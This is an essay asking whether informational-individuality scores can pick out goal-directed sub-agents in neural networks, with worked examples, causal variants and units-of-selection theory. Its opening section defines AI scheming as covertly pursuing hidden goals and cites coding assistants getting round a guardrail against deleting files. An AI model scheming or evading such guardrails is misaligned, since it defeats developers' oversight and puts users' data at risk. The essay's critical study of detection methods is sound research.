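# Informational Individuality, Units of Selection and Goals: Does One Imply the Others?

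## Why would anyone infer goals from informational autonomy?

Informational individuality is a proposed answer to the old biological problem of telling where a living thing ends and its surroundings begin. A cell has a membrane and a dog has a skin, but an ant colony has neither, and a human body holds about as many microbes as human cells. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its own future, without relying on membranes, genes or reproduction. Under this definition, individuality comes in degrees, which an observer can compute from a record of the aggregate's states. The definition is not restricted to living matter. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist and president of the Santa Fe Institute, counted companies,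 cities and artificial intelligence among the possible individuals.

We can apply such a score to an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a function of the sum, its activation, to the next layer. The score might pick out one subnetwork, which here means any subset of the weights or activations, whatever it does. If the subnetwork's present state largely predicts its next state, and the rest of the network adds little to the prediction, is the subnetwork an agent?

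The question is worth asking because a network's weights come from gradient descent rather than from a programmer. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* illustrates this procedure by computing the square root of two. The program starts from a guess, 1.0, and an error function, (x² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. At 1.0 the slope of the error is −4. The program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001, moves the guess in the opposite direction, to 1.004, and repeats the process until the slope is nearly zero. Training a network adjusts all of its weights this way at once, often billions of them, using an error function that measures how badly the network performs some task. Training therefore rewards performance without specifying which arrangement of weights should produce it.

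AI safety researchers worry about sub-agents, which are parts of a larger system that have their own goals. A goal here is an outcome that a system would change its behaviour to keep bringing about if circumstances changed. *Discovering Agents* similarly defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A sub-agent with goals might also scheme by pursuing a hidden goal while deliberately appearing to comply. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as covert misalignment, which excludes systems that openly work against their developers' intentions. The annotator guidelines in *SchemeArena* (2026) also require deliberate hiding, but they count only long-term goals of self-protection or gaining power. Both works apply the word to whole AI agents, such as coding assistants that get round a guardrail against deleting files.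 Looking for a schemer among the parts of a network also assumes that a part can scheme.

### The inference in four steps

Someone who answers yes to the question about the subnetwork probably reasons like this:

1. The part scores high on informational individuality.
2. So it persists as a unit.
3. So selection acts on it.
4. So it has goals of its own, which it might hide.

This four-step inference is a reconstruction, and few authors assert all of it. The closest to a full statement is an unsigned working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026). It defines a subsystem's causal power as the fraction of the future that the subsystem determines. The draft argues that systems that control their futures persist, so selection favours causal power, and the boundaries that maximise causal power are the boundaries of agents. But it assumes selection,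 since its central claim covers only "systems under selection pressure", and it argues that selection produces high causal power. The four-step inference needs the converse, that high causal power shows a system is under selection. This does not follow, because many unselected systems might have high causal power even if every selected system does. The draft also does not explain how to identify its agents' goals.

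Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, starts at a later step in the inference, with the self-maintenance of living things. From there he arrives at agency as a balance between two drives, curiosity and empowerment (roughly, keeping many reliable options open). He then proposes to detect mesa-optimizers, meaning optimizers that arise inside a trained system, by measuring how close their objectives come to an ideal agent's. His support is mostly a table that sorts six familiar instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, under the two drives. The table shows that the two categories are broad enough to cover these goals, but not that anything which maintains itself has the drives. Kapelko grants that the definition rests on rather weak formal grounds.

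Krakauer and colleagues are more guarded. They take it as evidence for individuality when a system transmits close to the maximum of information forward in time. They also think it fair to assume that an aggregate that lasts long enough could begin to replicate and so become a target of selection, which is much weaker than saying it already is one. Their argument does not involve goals, but their wording does encourage readers to go from individuality to selection and then to goals. The 2020 abstract describes selection as making "agent–environment" distinctions, and the first version of the paper, by Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), offered a way to detect "evolved individuals" without assuming that they exist. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, whom the 2020 paper cites for related work, propose an information-theoretic pattern as the basic building block of a definition of an agent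 in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, but leave the rest of the definition for later.

Step 3 is tempting partly because of how biologists measure fitness. Love and Brigandt point out in *Philosophical Dimensions of Individuality* that evolutionary biologists have to identify individuals before they can measure reproductive fitness, because measuring it involves counting them. A method that finds individuals can therefore look like a method that finds what selection acts on. But being countable is only a precondition for selection, which also requires the individuals to vary, pass on their traits and differ in fitness, the conditions that Richard Lewontin made standard.

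There is also a practical motive for the inference. Gunnar Zarncke, who founded the alignment nonprofit aintelope, argues in *Unsupervised agent discovery* that human intuition about agents works well unless an agent is spread out or lacks a physical boundary, and that missing an agent is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. He therefore wants a method that works on raw, unlabelled data. The Foresight Institute's project page *Gunnar Zarncke* (2026) says the aim is to see which parts of a system are acting and what they want, so that regulators don't have to rely on the designers' word. A score that needs only a record of states would be very convenient for that purpose.

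### Cato's proposal

The most direct link between the individuality measure and the search for optimizers is a comment that David Cato left on Flint's essay. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The square-root program qualifies because it still ends at 1.414 if someone overwrites its current guess with 3 halfway through. This definition treats the system as a whole, so Flint separately asks how far one can distinguish the thing that is optimizing from the thing it acts upon, which he calls duality. The distinction is easy to make when a robot moves a vase around a room, but it makes no sense to ask about it for a tree, since no part of the tree does the growing on behalf of the others.

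Cato proposed using the information-theoretic measure of individuality to answer this kind of question. The components are divided into a candidate subsystem and an environment, and the measure is how much information the subsystem shares with its own future state, with or without taking the environment into account. The robot's atoms do well on this test because an observer can learn a lot about their next state from their present state, and very little about it from the other atoms in the room. In the tree, according to Cato, the whole is an optimizing system, but no subset of atoms achieves the target alone.

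The vase also does well on this test, which weakens the example. If the robot carries the vase around for an afternoon, the vase occupies many positions, and its position at one moment predicts its position a second later very well. Knowing what the robot is doing improves the prediction while the robot holds the vase, but hardly at all while the vase stands on a shelf. So the measure may well separate the robot from the room, but it also separates the vase from the room, and Flint asked whether the robot or the vase is doing the optimizing. Cato gave no calculation for either. He also goes from the score to the optimizer without mentioning selection, the middle step in the chain.

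### Entropy and shared information

To see what a high score amounts to, one needs three quantities from information theory, the field that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, since the result is never in doubt, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

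Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Let X be the toss of a fair coin and Y a clerk's written record of it. If the clerk never errs, the toss and the record share 1 bit. If the clerk writes down the wrong side 10% of the time, at random, then someone who saw the toss is still 0.47 bits uncertain about the record, and the two share only 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003), in a textbook on information theory, gives the same figure for the capacity of a communication channel that flips one bit in ten. It may seem odd that a record with 90% of its entries right should carry barely half the information, but the reader of the record has no idea which entries are the wrong ones. A clerk who guesses shares nothing with the coin. A clerk who always writes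 the opposite of what happened shares the full bit, because mutual information registers how well one thing predicts another and takes no account of resemblance.

The third quantity, conditional mutual information, asks what X reveals about Y to someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

Suppose two clerks record the same coin toss, and each independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. Their records agree in 82% of cases and share about 0.32 bits of information. Someone who saw the coin learns nothing more about one record from the other, so the mutual information conditional on the coin is zero. This is because the records are related only through the coin. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes down only whether they match. The first coin alone gives no information about what was written, but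 it gives one bit to someone who already knows the second coin.

A*, the simplest of the three scores that Krakauer and colleagues define, is the mutual information between a part's present state, which takes the place of the coin, and its next state, which takes the place of the record. The other two, A and nC, bring in the environment by conditioning. A switch that is on half the time and keeps its setting at nine steps out of ten has an A* of 0.53 bits. If it keeps its setting at 99 steps out of 100, A* rises to 0.92 bits, where the maximum is 1 bit.

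Even theories that define agency with quantities like these do not always give agents the highest values. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) takes the information that an agent's state and action together share with the next state, and divides it by the sum of the entropies of the state, the action and the next state. This ratio cannot exceed one half, because two things cannot share more information than either contains. According to the theory, a system that acts always stays below that limit, so agents "trade maximal predictability for the ability to act". The ratio is a different quantity from A*, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does count against the assumption that a more predictable part must be more of an agent.

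### What a counterexample settles

Each step of the inference has the form "every X is a Y", so a single X that is not a Y refutes it. The sticky switch refutes the leap from the first step to the last, because it scores 0.92 out of 1 and there is no outcome that it would change its behaviour to bring about. The switch doesn't show which step fails. At least one must, but the others may hold, and a step that fails in general may hold under some added condition. A defender could, for example, restrict the claim to parts of networks that developers have trained to act over long periods, and a critic would then need a counterexample from that class. Both sides also have to keep their definitions fixed. Loosening "goal" until the switch has one would save the inference but make it irrelevant to scheming.

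Even if "every X is Y" is false, X can still be evidence for Y, as long as X is more common among things that are Y than among things that are not. In a made-up example, a network has 1,000 candidate parts, 10 of which are sub-agents, and a measure flags 9 of the sub-agents and 99 of the other 990 parts. "Every flagged part is a sub-agent" is then badly false, since 99 of the 108 flagged parts are not sub-agents. But a flagged part has about an 8% chance of being a sub-agent, compared with 1% for a part picked at random, so the list would help someone who had time to inspect a hundred parts. The measure would be worthless if it had also flagged nine tenths of the parts that are not sub-agents.

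Much therefore depends on how often a measure flags things that are not agents, and there are known ways for that to happen. Maxwell Ramstead, then a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, objected in Quanta Magazine that the framework of Krakauer and colleagues could apply equally well to any kind of system and needs something more to distinguish living things from hurricanes. Zarncke warns that a variable can look like memory merely because it changes slowly. His own method, which groups variables by mutual information and then tests whether each group has a boundary, would count separate solar panels as one agent if they all responded to the sun in the same way. He would infer goals in a separate, later step, using inverse reinforcement learning to look for the reward function that best explains the candidate's observed behaviour.

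Another problem with this chain is that each link can be evidence for the next without the first being evidence for the last. For example, learning that a die roll is 1 or 2 makes it more likely that the roll is 2 or 3, and learning that it is 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it is 3 or 4. But learning that it is 1 or 2 rules out 3 and 4. In the same way, high scores could be evidence of persistence, persistence of selection, and selection of goals, even if high scores were no evidence of goals, or were evidence against them. The only way to find out whether high scores are evidence of goals is to compare the two directly, in systems where someone has established the goals independently.

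## What do measures of informational individuality measure?

We need to know what makes a score high before we can compare the scores with goals. Krakauer and colleagues start from a record of measurements over time, such as the firing rates of neurons. They divide the measured variables into the candidate individual, which they call the system, and its environment, which is everything else. The system's state at the next time step, S′, depends on its present state S and the environment's present state E, usually with some randomness. The environment's next state depends on the same two things. Earlier states matter only through their effect on the present states.

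The initial sorting of variables into a system and an environment is arbitrary. Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to split n variables, or more than a billion for 30 variables. The scores are supposed to show which splits identify an individual.

### Two ways of dividing the credit

Together, the present states of the system and the environment give a certain amount of information about the system's next state:

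I(S,E; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S,E).

To score the system, one has to decide how much of this to credit to it. There are two ways of splitting the total:

I(S,E; S′) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S,E; S′) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

Both equations always hold. The upper one attributes to the system all the information that its present state provides about its next state, and then attributes to the environment whatever the environment adds. The lower one starts with the environment instead. The order matters if S and E carry some of the same information, because that information is attributed to whichever comes first. It also matters if S and E are informative only in combination, because that information is attributed to whichever comes last.

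Krakauer and colleagues use three of these four terms as scores:

- A* = I(S′;S), how well the system predicts itself.
- A = I(S′;S|E), how much the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- nC = I(S′;E|S), how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

nC stands for non-closure, and a system with an nC of zero is informationally closed. The environment may still affect a closed system, as long as the system's own state already predicts the effect.

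Each score goes with a type of individual. A high A* indicates an organismal individual, which holds a lot of private information and is well adapted, so that its state reflects its surroundings. A high A indicates a colonial individual, as with microbes, which share little information with their surroundings and adapt through constant interaction with them. A high nC indicates an environmentally determined individual, such as a vortex that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid. These pairings are fairly loose. In the 2014 version of the paper, Krakauer and colleagues expected organisms to have a high A and colonies a high A* − A.

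Bourrat rejects nC as a score of individuality because it relates the system to its environment, whereas an individual is supposed to carry its own information forward. A low nC is no better as a criterion, since a coin tossed afresh at every step has an nC of zero but carries no information forward.

The other two scores come from earlier work on autonomy by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues. They recommended conditioning on the environment, as A does, if the system cannot influence it at all, and leaving the environment out, as A* does, if the system fully controls it. This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing which of the two controls the other, and an observer who is still looking for the individuals in a record of states probably doesn't know that.

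### Three one-bit systems

The differences are easiest to see in systems with a single bit, which is either on or off.

The *memory bit* is the sticky switch again. It keeps its setting on nine steps out of ten, whatever the environment does, and its A* is 0.53. Knowing the environment makes no difference, so A is also 0.53 and nC is 0.

The *copying bit* has no memory. At each step, it takes the value its environment had one step earlier. The environment is another bit, which flips 10% of the time, so the copying bit's successive states agree 90% of the time and A* is again 0.53. But E determines S′ exactly, so A is 0. S alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about S′, which E removes, so nC is 0.47.

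The *XOR bit* has an environment consisting of a fair coin, tossed at every step. The bit flips if the coin lands heads and stays the same if it lands tails. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logical operation that returns 1 when its two inputs differ.) Neither the bit's present state nor the coin alone helps predict the bit's next state, but the two together determine it. So A* is 0, while A and nC are both 1.

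A* therefore cannot distinguish a bit with its own memory from a bit that copies something else that has a memory. A distinguishes them, but it has its highest possible value for the XOR bit, which looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone who can't see the environment.

These bits are the extremes of an example from Krakauer and colleagues, who also pair one bit with a one-bit environment. They vary three parameters: α for the influence of the bit's own last state, β for that of the environment, and γ for that of the two in combination. A high α alone gives a memory bit, a high β alone gives a copying bit, and a high γ alone gives the XOR bit with the labels swapped. They try this first with a random environment and then with one that has a memory and flips about 1.8% of the time. A bit that copies perfectly has an A* of 0 and an nC of 1 in the random environment, but an A* of 0.87 and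 an nC of 0.13 in the environment with a memory.

Krakauer and colleagues interpret this pattern as the system adapting to its environment and internalising information that used to flow in from outside. But the bit follows the same rule in both cases. The score rises from 0 to 0.87 only because the environment has become easier to predict, so the score is a poor measure of anything the bit does.

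### Shared, unique and synergistic information

Krakauer and colleagues define their types more finely by using partial information decomposition, which divides the information about S′ into four parts: information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, shared information that either supplies alone, and synergistic information that only the two together supply. A* is the shared part plus the system's unique part, A is the synergistic part plus the system's unique part, and nC is the synergistic part plus the environment's unique part.

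The memory bit has only unique information (0.53 bits). The copying bit has 0.53 bits of shared information and 0.47 bits unique to the environment. The XOR bit has only synergistic information (one bit). These values follow from the scores alone if none of the four parts can be negative.

Usually the scores don't determine the division. Suppose two fair coins set S and E, and the system's next state, S′, is on exactly when both are on. S and E each give 0.31 bits about S′ on their own, and together they give 0.81. If S and E give the same 0.31 bits, the system has no unique information and 0.5 bits are synergistic. If they give different information, the system has 0.31 unique bits and only 0.19 are synergistic. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) includes a proof that any measure with three commonly wanted properties must treat the information as different,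 because the coins are independent. But *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that no measure can have all the properties people want, because some of the most basic ones conflict.

Krakauer and colleagues say that the choice is disputed and that they use the decomposition only to support intuition. The three scores don't depend on it. But the information unique to the system is the part Krakauer and colleagues describe as maintained by the system, and in the two-coin example this is either 0.31 bits or zero, depending on the choice.

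They also interpret the difference A* − A, which equals shared minus synergistic information, as a measure of nature versus nurture. A large difference supposedly means that the system encodes its environment innately, for example by inheritance. But the copying bit scores 0.53 on this measure even though it inherits nothing.

### Bourrat's causal score

Bourrat's main objection to A* is that it measures association rather than causation. He holds that an individual "propagates" information only if its earlier states help cause its later ones. He calls something merely a reconstructed entity if the environment rebuilds it at every step and it cannot change its own future. The copying bit fits this description because, whatever value an experimenter gives it, it will have the environment's value one step later.

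His replacement is

Â = I(S′; Ŝ),

where the hat means that someone sets the system's present state from outside instead of observing it. If the experimenter sets it by tossing a coin, the toss breaks any connection between S and E, so whatever S then reveals about S′ must come from its own effect. The memory bit has an Â of 0.53 and the copying bit has an Â of 0, which is the distinction that A* missed. The result can depend on how often the experimenter chooses each state. Bourrat allows a uniform choice or one that matches the population, depending on the purpose. For the bits here the two coincide.

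For these two bits Â equals A, and Bourrat argues that the two measures are equivalent throughout the original model of Krakauer and colleagues. He reasons that one can often work out the result of an intervention from observations alone, by adjusting for anything that might influence both the cause and the effect. In this model that is E, so he concludes that Â can be calculated as I(S′;S|E), which is A. He adds that the two measures differ in richer models, for instance if the system and the environment also affect each other within a time step.

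The XOR bit shows that they already come apart in the original model. Suppose an experimenter sets the bit by tossing a coin and leaves the environment random, as it was. The bit's next state is on half the time, whichever way the experimenter set it, so Â is 0. But A is 1. The adjustment that Bourrat relies on is valid for probabilities:

P(s′ | do(s)) = Σₑ P(e) P(s′ | s, e),

where do(s) means that someone has set the system to s. This formula averages over the states of the environment, and Â then measures the information that remains in the average. A does the averaging last, after measuring the information separately for each state of the environment. With the XOR bit, half of the environment's states preserve S and the other half invert it, so averaging first leaves nothing.

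The two scores match for this bit only if the experimenter also holds the environment at a known value. Then S completely determines S′, and the causal information is 1 bit. Ay and Polani's measure of information flow lets the experimenter set other variables in this way, and *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) uses it like this on cellular automata (grids of cells that all update by the same rule). Bourrat also holds the environment fixed in one of his criteria for new evolutionary individuals. If the environment is not held fixed, Â can equal A*, the score it was meant to replace. This happens if S and E are independent and the experimenter sets S to each state as often as it normally occurs, because there is then no confounding to remove.

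Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, had already used an XOR example to make the same objection to averaging over the other cause. They also showed that conditioning on the other cause fails, because the conditional information vanishes when one cause is a copy of the other. A similar failure occurs in the model of Krakauer and colleagues if the environment records the memory bit, so that E is always the bit's value one step earlier. The bit works exactly as before, and Â is still 0.53, but A falls to 0.21 because the bit adds less information once the record is known. If the bit is more reliable and flips only 1% of the time, A* and Â rise to 0.92 while A falls to 0.06. So A isn't a measure of causal influence either, and holding the environment fixed doesn't restore the equivalence here.

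Janzing and colleagues propose a different measure. They imagine cutting the connection through which S affects S′ and feeding the loose end with a random value, drawn from the states that S normally takes. The strength of the connection is how far this changes the statistics of the whole system, in bits. The results for the four bits are:

| System | A* | A | nC | Â | Janzing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
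| Memory bit | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Copying bit | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory bit with a recording environment | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A and the measure of Janzing and colleagues (last column) both give a positive value to every bit whose present state affects its next state, and zero to the copying bit, whose present state has no effect. But when the environment records the memory bit, A falls from 0.53 to 0.21, although the bit works exactly as before, while the measure of Janzing and colleagues stays at 0.53. That makes theirs the best of the five as a measure of causal influence. Whether it is also the best measure of individuality depends on whether the XOR bit should count as an individual. The bit's state strongly affects its next state, but nothing about it stays recognisably the same. Someone who thinks an individual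 must keep its integrity over time may well prefer Â, which gives the XOR bit zero.

### How the scores depend on the record

The values in the table assume that each system has been running for a long time. Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, object that the scores of Krakauer and colleagues depend on which states are in the record, and therefore on how the system started and how long it ran. For example, if thousands of memory bits all start in the "on" position, A* computed across them is 0 at the first step, because they are all in the same state. It is 0.21 at the second step and 0.33 at the third, and then climbs towards 0.53, although every bit follows the same rule throughout. A variable that a regulator holds perfectly constant also scores zero, because its state never varies.

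The length of a time step matters too. An observer who looks at the memory bit at every step gets an A* of 0.53, and one who looks only at every tenth step gets less than 0.01. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope the search for individuals will itself reveal the right time scale.

Yang and colleagues avoid the dependence on starting conditions by imagining that both the system and the environment are set uniformly at random, so the result depends only on the rule that the system follows. They checked this on all 256 of the simplest cellular automata. Under some rules, the ordinary mutual information between a cell's successive states varied a lot with the starting pattern, while their own measure, by construction, did not. They recommend the synergistic part of their measure, which they call flexibility, as an indicator of life-like systems. This version fixes the problem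 with the record, but a system as simple as the XOR bit, with its one bit of synergy, still has the highest flexibility that a one-bit system can have.

### Why the scores do not find a boundary

The scores were supposed to help an observer choose among the billion or so ways of drawing the boundary. Krakauer and colleagues themselves report that A* and A cannot do this, because neither score ever falls when the system gets larger. If one moves some variables ΔS from the environment into the system, the new A* is

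A* + I(ΔS′;S|S′) + I(S′,ΔS′;ΔS|S),

and neither of the added terms can be negative. A similar equation holds for A. Two memory bits in different houses, with no connection between them, have a joint A* of 1.06, which is twice what either has alone. A hundred of them have 53. The highest score always goes to the system that contains everything in the record.

The 2014 version was more optimistic and proposed enlarging the system until a further addition no longer improved its ability to predict its own future. It correctly pointed out that adding a second person's limbs to an organism, for example, would be unlikely to improve our prediction of the organism. But A* measures how well the enlarged system predicts all of itself, not just the original organism, and the second person's limbs are fairly good predictors of where they will be a moment later.

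Looking at nC as well doesn't solve the problem. It can rise or fall as the system grows, but it is zero once the system includes everything and leaves no environment. By 2020 Krakauer and colleagues had concluded that a precise boundary would require a penalty on the system's size, but they did not say how large the penalty should be, even though it would determine where the boundary falls. A penalty of 0.1 bits per added variable would make the hundred memory bits one individual, while at 0.6 bits none of them would be worth including.

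Dividing by entropy is an obvious alternative, and Bourrat does this with Â when he compares candidate levels of individuality. This can give the right answer, but it can also favour including a part that does nothing. If an experimenter sets the copying bit and the environment it copies by separate coin tosses, the environment alone has an Â of 0.53 out of a possible 1, and the pair has 1 bit out of a possible 2, or 0.5. The environment scores slightly higher, as it should, since the copying bit has no effect on anything. But if the environment flipped 20% of the time instead of 10%, it would score only 0.28 alone, while the pair would still score 0.5.

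Bourrat also grants that Â does not distinguish a whole individual from a part of one, such as a tissue or half an organism. He suggests looking for the coarsest description that maximizes Â, and leaves the details to future work.

The scores may still be useful when someone has already drawn the boundary. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* computes A* and A* − A for programs that learn from rewards, and finds that the autonomy measures agree with an intuitive understanding of autonomy. But the programmer specifies from the start what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment, so this agreement is not evidence that the scores could be used to find the boundary.

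### Telling exact copies apart

A different problem arises when a record contains two identical things. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, treats it in cellular automata, where the rule is deterministic and an observer may have only a single run. Entropy requires probabilities, so it is of little use there. Doubrovinski instead uses algorithmic information, which measures the information in a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, but a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. The information in one string given another is the length of the shortest program that prints the first with the second as input. For two exact copies this is only a few bits, since the program just has to repeat its input. So the contents of two copies can't show whether they are two individuals or one.

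Interventions can test whether one region transmits information to another. The experimenter replaces the contents of a region with some other pattern, runs the automaton, and examines a later region. The earlier region *transmits* to the later one if a program of at most k bits can locate the later region and, for at least three quarters of all possible patterns, one can reconstruct the replacement from the later region with at most k bits of help. The two regions are *separated* if, for at least three quarters of the patterns, the later region contains at most k bits about the replacement. A lineage is a sequence of regions, one for each time step, in which the contents change by at most k bits per step and each region transmits to all its successors. Lineages belong to the same individual if changes can pass between them, either directly or through other lineages.

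Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus. People replace the ship's planks one at a time, store the old ones, and later reassemble them into a second ship. Before the replacement, a change to the original ship can reach both later ships, so there is one individual. Afterwards, a change to the stored planks reaches only the reassembled ship and a change to the hull reaches only the repaired one, so there are two individuals, and there is no further fact about which is the original.

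The paper also proves that neither information nor intervention is enough on its own. The proof consists of two pairs of automata simple enough to check by hand. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, formulated the definitions and proved the results under Doubrovinski's direction.

The first pair of automata shows that information is not enough. Each cell has two layers. At the start, the upper layer contains two copies of a pattern, some distance apart, and the lower layer is empty. One automaton never changes anything. The other moves only the lower layer, one cell to the right at every step. Since the lower layer is empty, both automata produce the same run, in which nothing changes, so any measure that uses only the run must give the same result for both. But if an experimenter writes something into the lower layer of the left-hand copy, it stays there in the first automaton and eventually reaches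 the right-hand copy in the second.

The second pair shows that one has to measure how much of a change arrives, not just which interventions make a difference. Here each cell holds several bits, say eight. One automaton moves the contents of every cell one place to the right. The other does the same, but also reduces the contents to a single bit that records whether the number of ones was odd or even. If each cell starts with at most a single one, in the first position, the reduction changes nothing, so the two runs are again identical. The same interventions also make a difference in both, because changing any one of the eight bits changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. But the first automaton passes on all eight bits of a change, while the second passes on only one.

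This is a stronger objection to A* and A than the copying bit, because it applies to every measure computed from the run alone. It doesn't establish that Doubrovinski's definitions are right, and he claims only that both ingredients are necessary, not that his way of combining them is the only one. Ay and Polani's information flow already combines the two, and Doubrovinski shows that transmission and separation are close counterparts of it for a single fixed background. He mainly adds the ability to follow individuals over time as they divide and merge.

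Doubrovinski's definitions include a version of the penalty on size that Krakauer and colleagues lacked. A descendant of a region must be connected and close to the smallest connected region that receives the original region's changes, because otherwise any sufficiently large and simple region would qualify. This limits the descendants, but the experimenter still has to choose the starting region. Doubrovinski therefore considers all starting regions at once, which produces a nested structure of individuals within individuals. He then looks for preferred sizes by checking whether changes inside a region reach its successor in full while changes in a ring around the region have almost no effect on the successor.

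The example Doubrovinski analyses in most detail has no preferred individuals. Under the parity rule on a square grid, where a cell's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of its neighbours are on, any square pattern q cells wide splits into four separated individuals within q steps, and exact copies of the pattern appear at later times that are powers of two. But the test for preferred regions gives the same result for the pattern as for any other region of the same shape, including an empty one. Doubrovinski thinks a rule with preferred individuals would need self-repairing membranes, and he leaves constructing such a rule as an open problem. He also leaves open whether the four copies are a case of self-reproduction, because the record of descent is not enough to determine whether the pattern or the rule made them.

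## Is an informational individual a unit of selection?

The parity rule turns one square into four, and a pattern that multiplies looks like something natural selection could act on. But selection requires more than copies. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (fitness differences).
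3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability).

The four squares are identical, so they fail the first condition. If an experimenter altered one of them, they would still fail the second, because the parity rule copies every pattern equally readily.

The conditions don't mention genes or organisms, so any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents will do, including culture. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a mixture of an enzyme and chemical building blocks. The original RNA and one mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added an inhibitor, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and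 the original every 4.1. At those rates, a population that started with equal numbers of each would have over a thousand mutants for every original after 41 minutes.

Biologists distinguish two roles in selection. Richard Dawkins used "replicator" for anything that leaves copies of itself, such as a gene. The philosopher David Hull added the "interactor", which interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that affects how many copies the replicators leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) gives the example of a deer that outruns its predators. The deer is an interactor, and the genes that make it fast are replicators. *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection* (Gould and Lloyd, 1999) treats interactors as the causal unit of selection. An informational individual resembles both, since it passes on information like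 a replicator and stands apart from its environment like an interactor. This may be why it is easy to mistake for a unit of selection.

### The Price equation and its groups

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is a member's trait value, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a member's trait value and the average trait value of its offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, so the first term represents selection. The second term, where E means the average, represents any bias in inheritance.

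Suppose a dish contains eight bacteria, four resistant to an antibiotic (z = 1) and four susceptible (z = 0). With a little antibiotic in the dish, each resistant bacterium leaves three descendants and each susceptible one leaves one. If they all breed true, 12 of the 16 descendants are resistant, so the resistant share rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of descendants is 2, so the first term is 0.25, which is the whole change.

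Now suppose a third of the descendants of resistant bacteria lose their resistance. Only 8 of the 16 are then resistant, the second term is −0.25, and the population doesn't change, even though it still has variation, fitness differences and heritability. These conditions are therefore not sufficient for evolution, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) argued in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Lewontin called them sufficient in a 1985 version of the conditions, which *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes.

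Biologists also use a version of the equation for groups. It splits the covariance into a between-group part, which is the covariance of groups' average trait with their average fitness, and the average covariance within groups. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, proposes the between-group share of selection as a measure of how far the groups are individuals in the evolutionary sense. The share is 0 if all selection happens within groups and 1 if it all happens between them.

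The trouble is that someone has to choose the groups. An observer could draw two circles on the dish, each around four of the original bacteria, in several ways:

| Resistant bacteria in each circle | Covariance between circles | Covariance within circles | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The circles have no effect on the bacteria, which divide the same way in each case. The between-group covariance is what biologists call a cross-level by-product, a statistical pattern at one level that results from selection at another. The equation takes the grouping as an input, so, as Bourrat points out, it can't justify that grouping.

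The philosopher James Griesemer made a similar objection to using Lewontin's conditions to define units. To tell whether the members of a population vary and reproduce, one must already know what the members are. This is a serious problem for explaining how new units arose, for example when single cells became parts of the first animals. In *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, Charlat, Ariew and colleagues (2021) call this a paradox, since biologists treat individuals as both an ingredient and a product of selection.

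Charlat and colleagues suggest measuring many traits at many scales and looking for the level at which selection accounts for most of the change in all of them. This would expose some arbitrary groupings. For example, if a second trait affected division but was spread evenly across the circles, all selection on that trait would be within circles, even if one circle contained all the resistant bacteria. But if each circle contained a clone, whose members shared all their traits, all selection on every trait would be between circles, even though the circles had no effect. Clarke thinks by-products can be avoided, and looks for mechanisms that give a group the capacity to undergo selection as a unit.

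Krakauer and colleagues propose their measures as a principled way to choose the groups for the Price equation, and Bourrat endorses the idea. The individuality score would then help us study selection, a more modest role than showing that something is a unit of selection.

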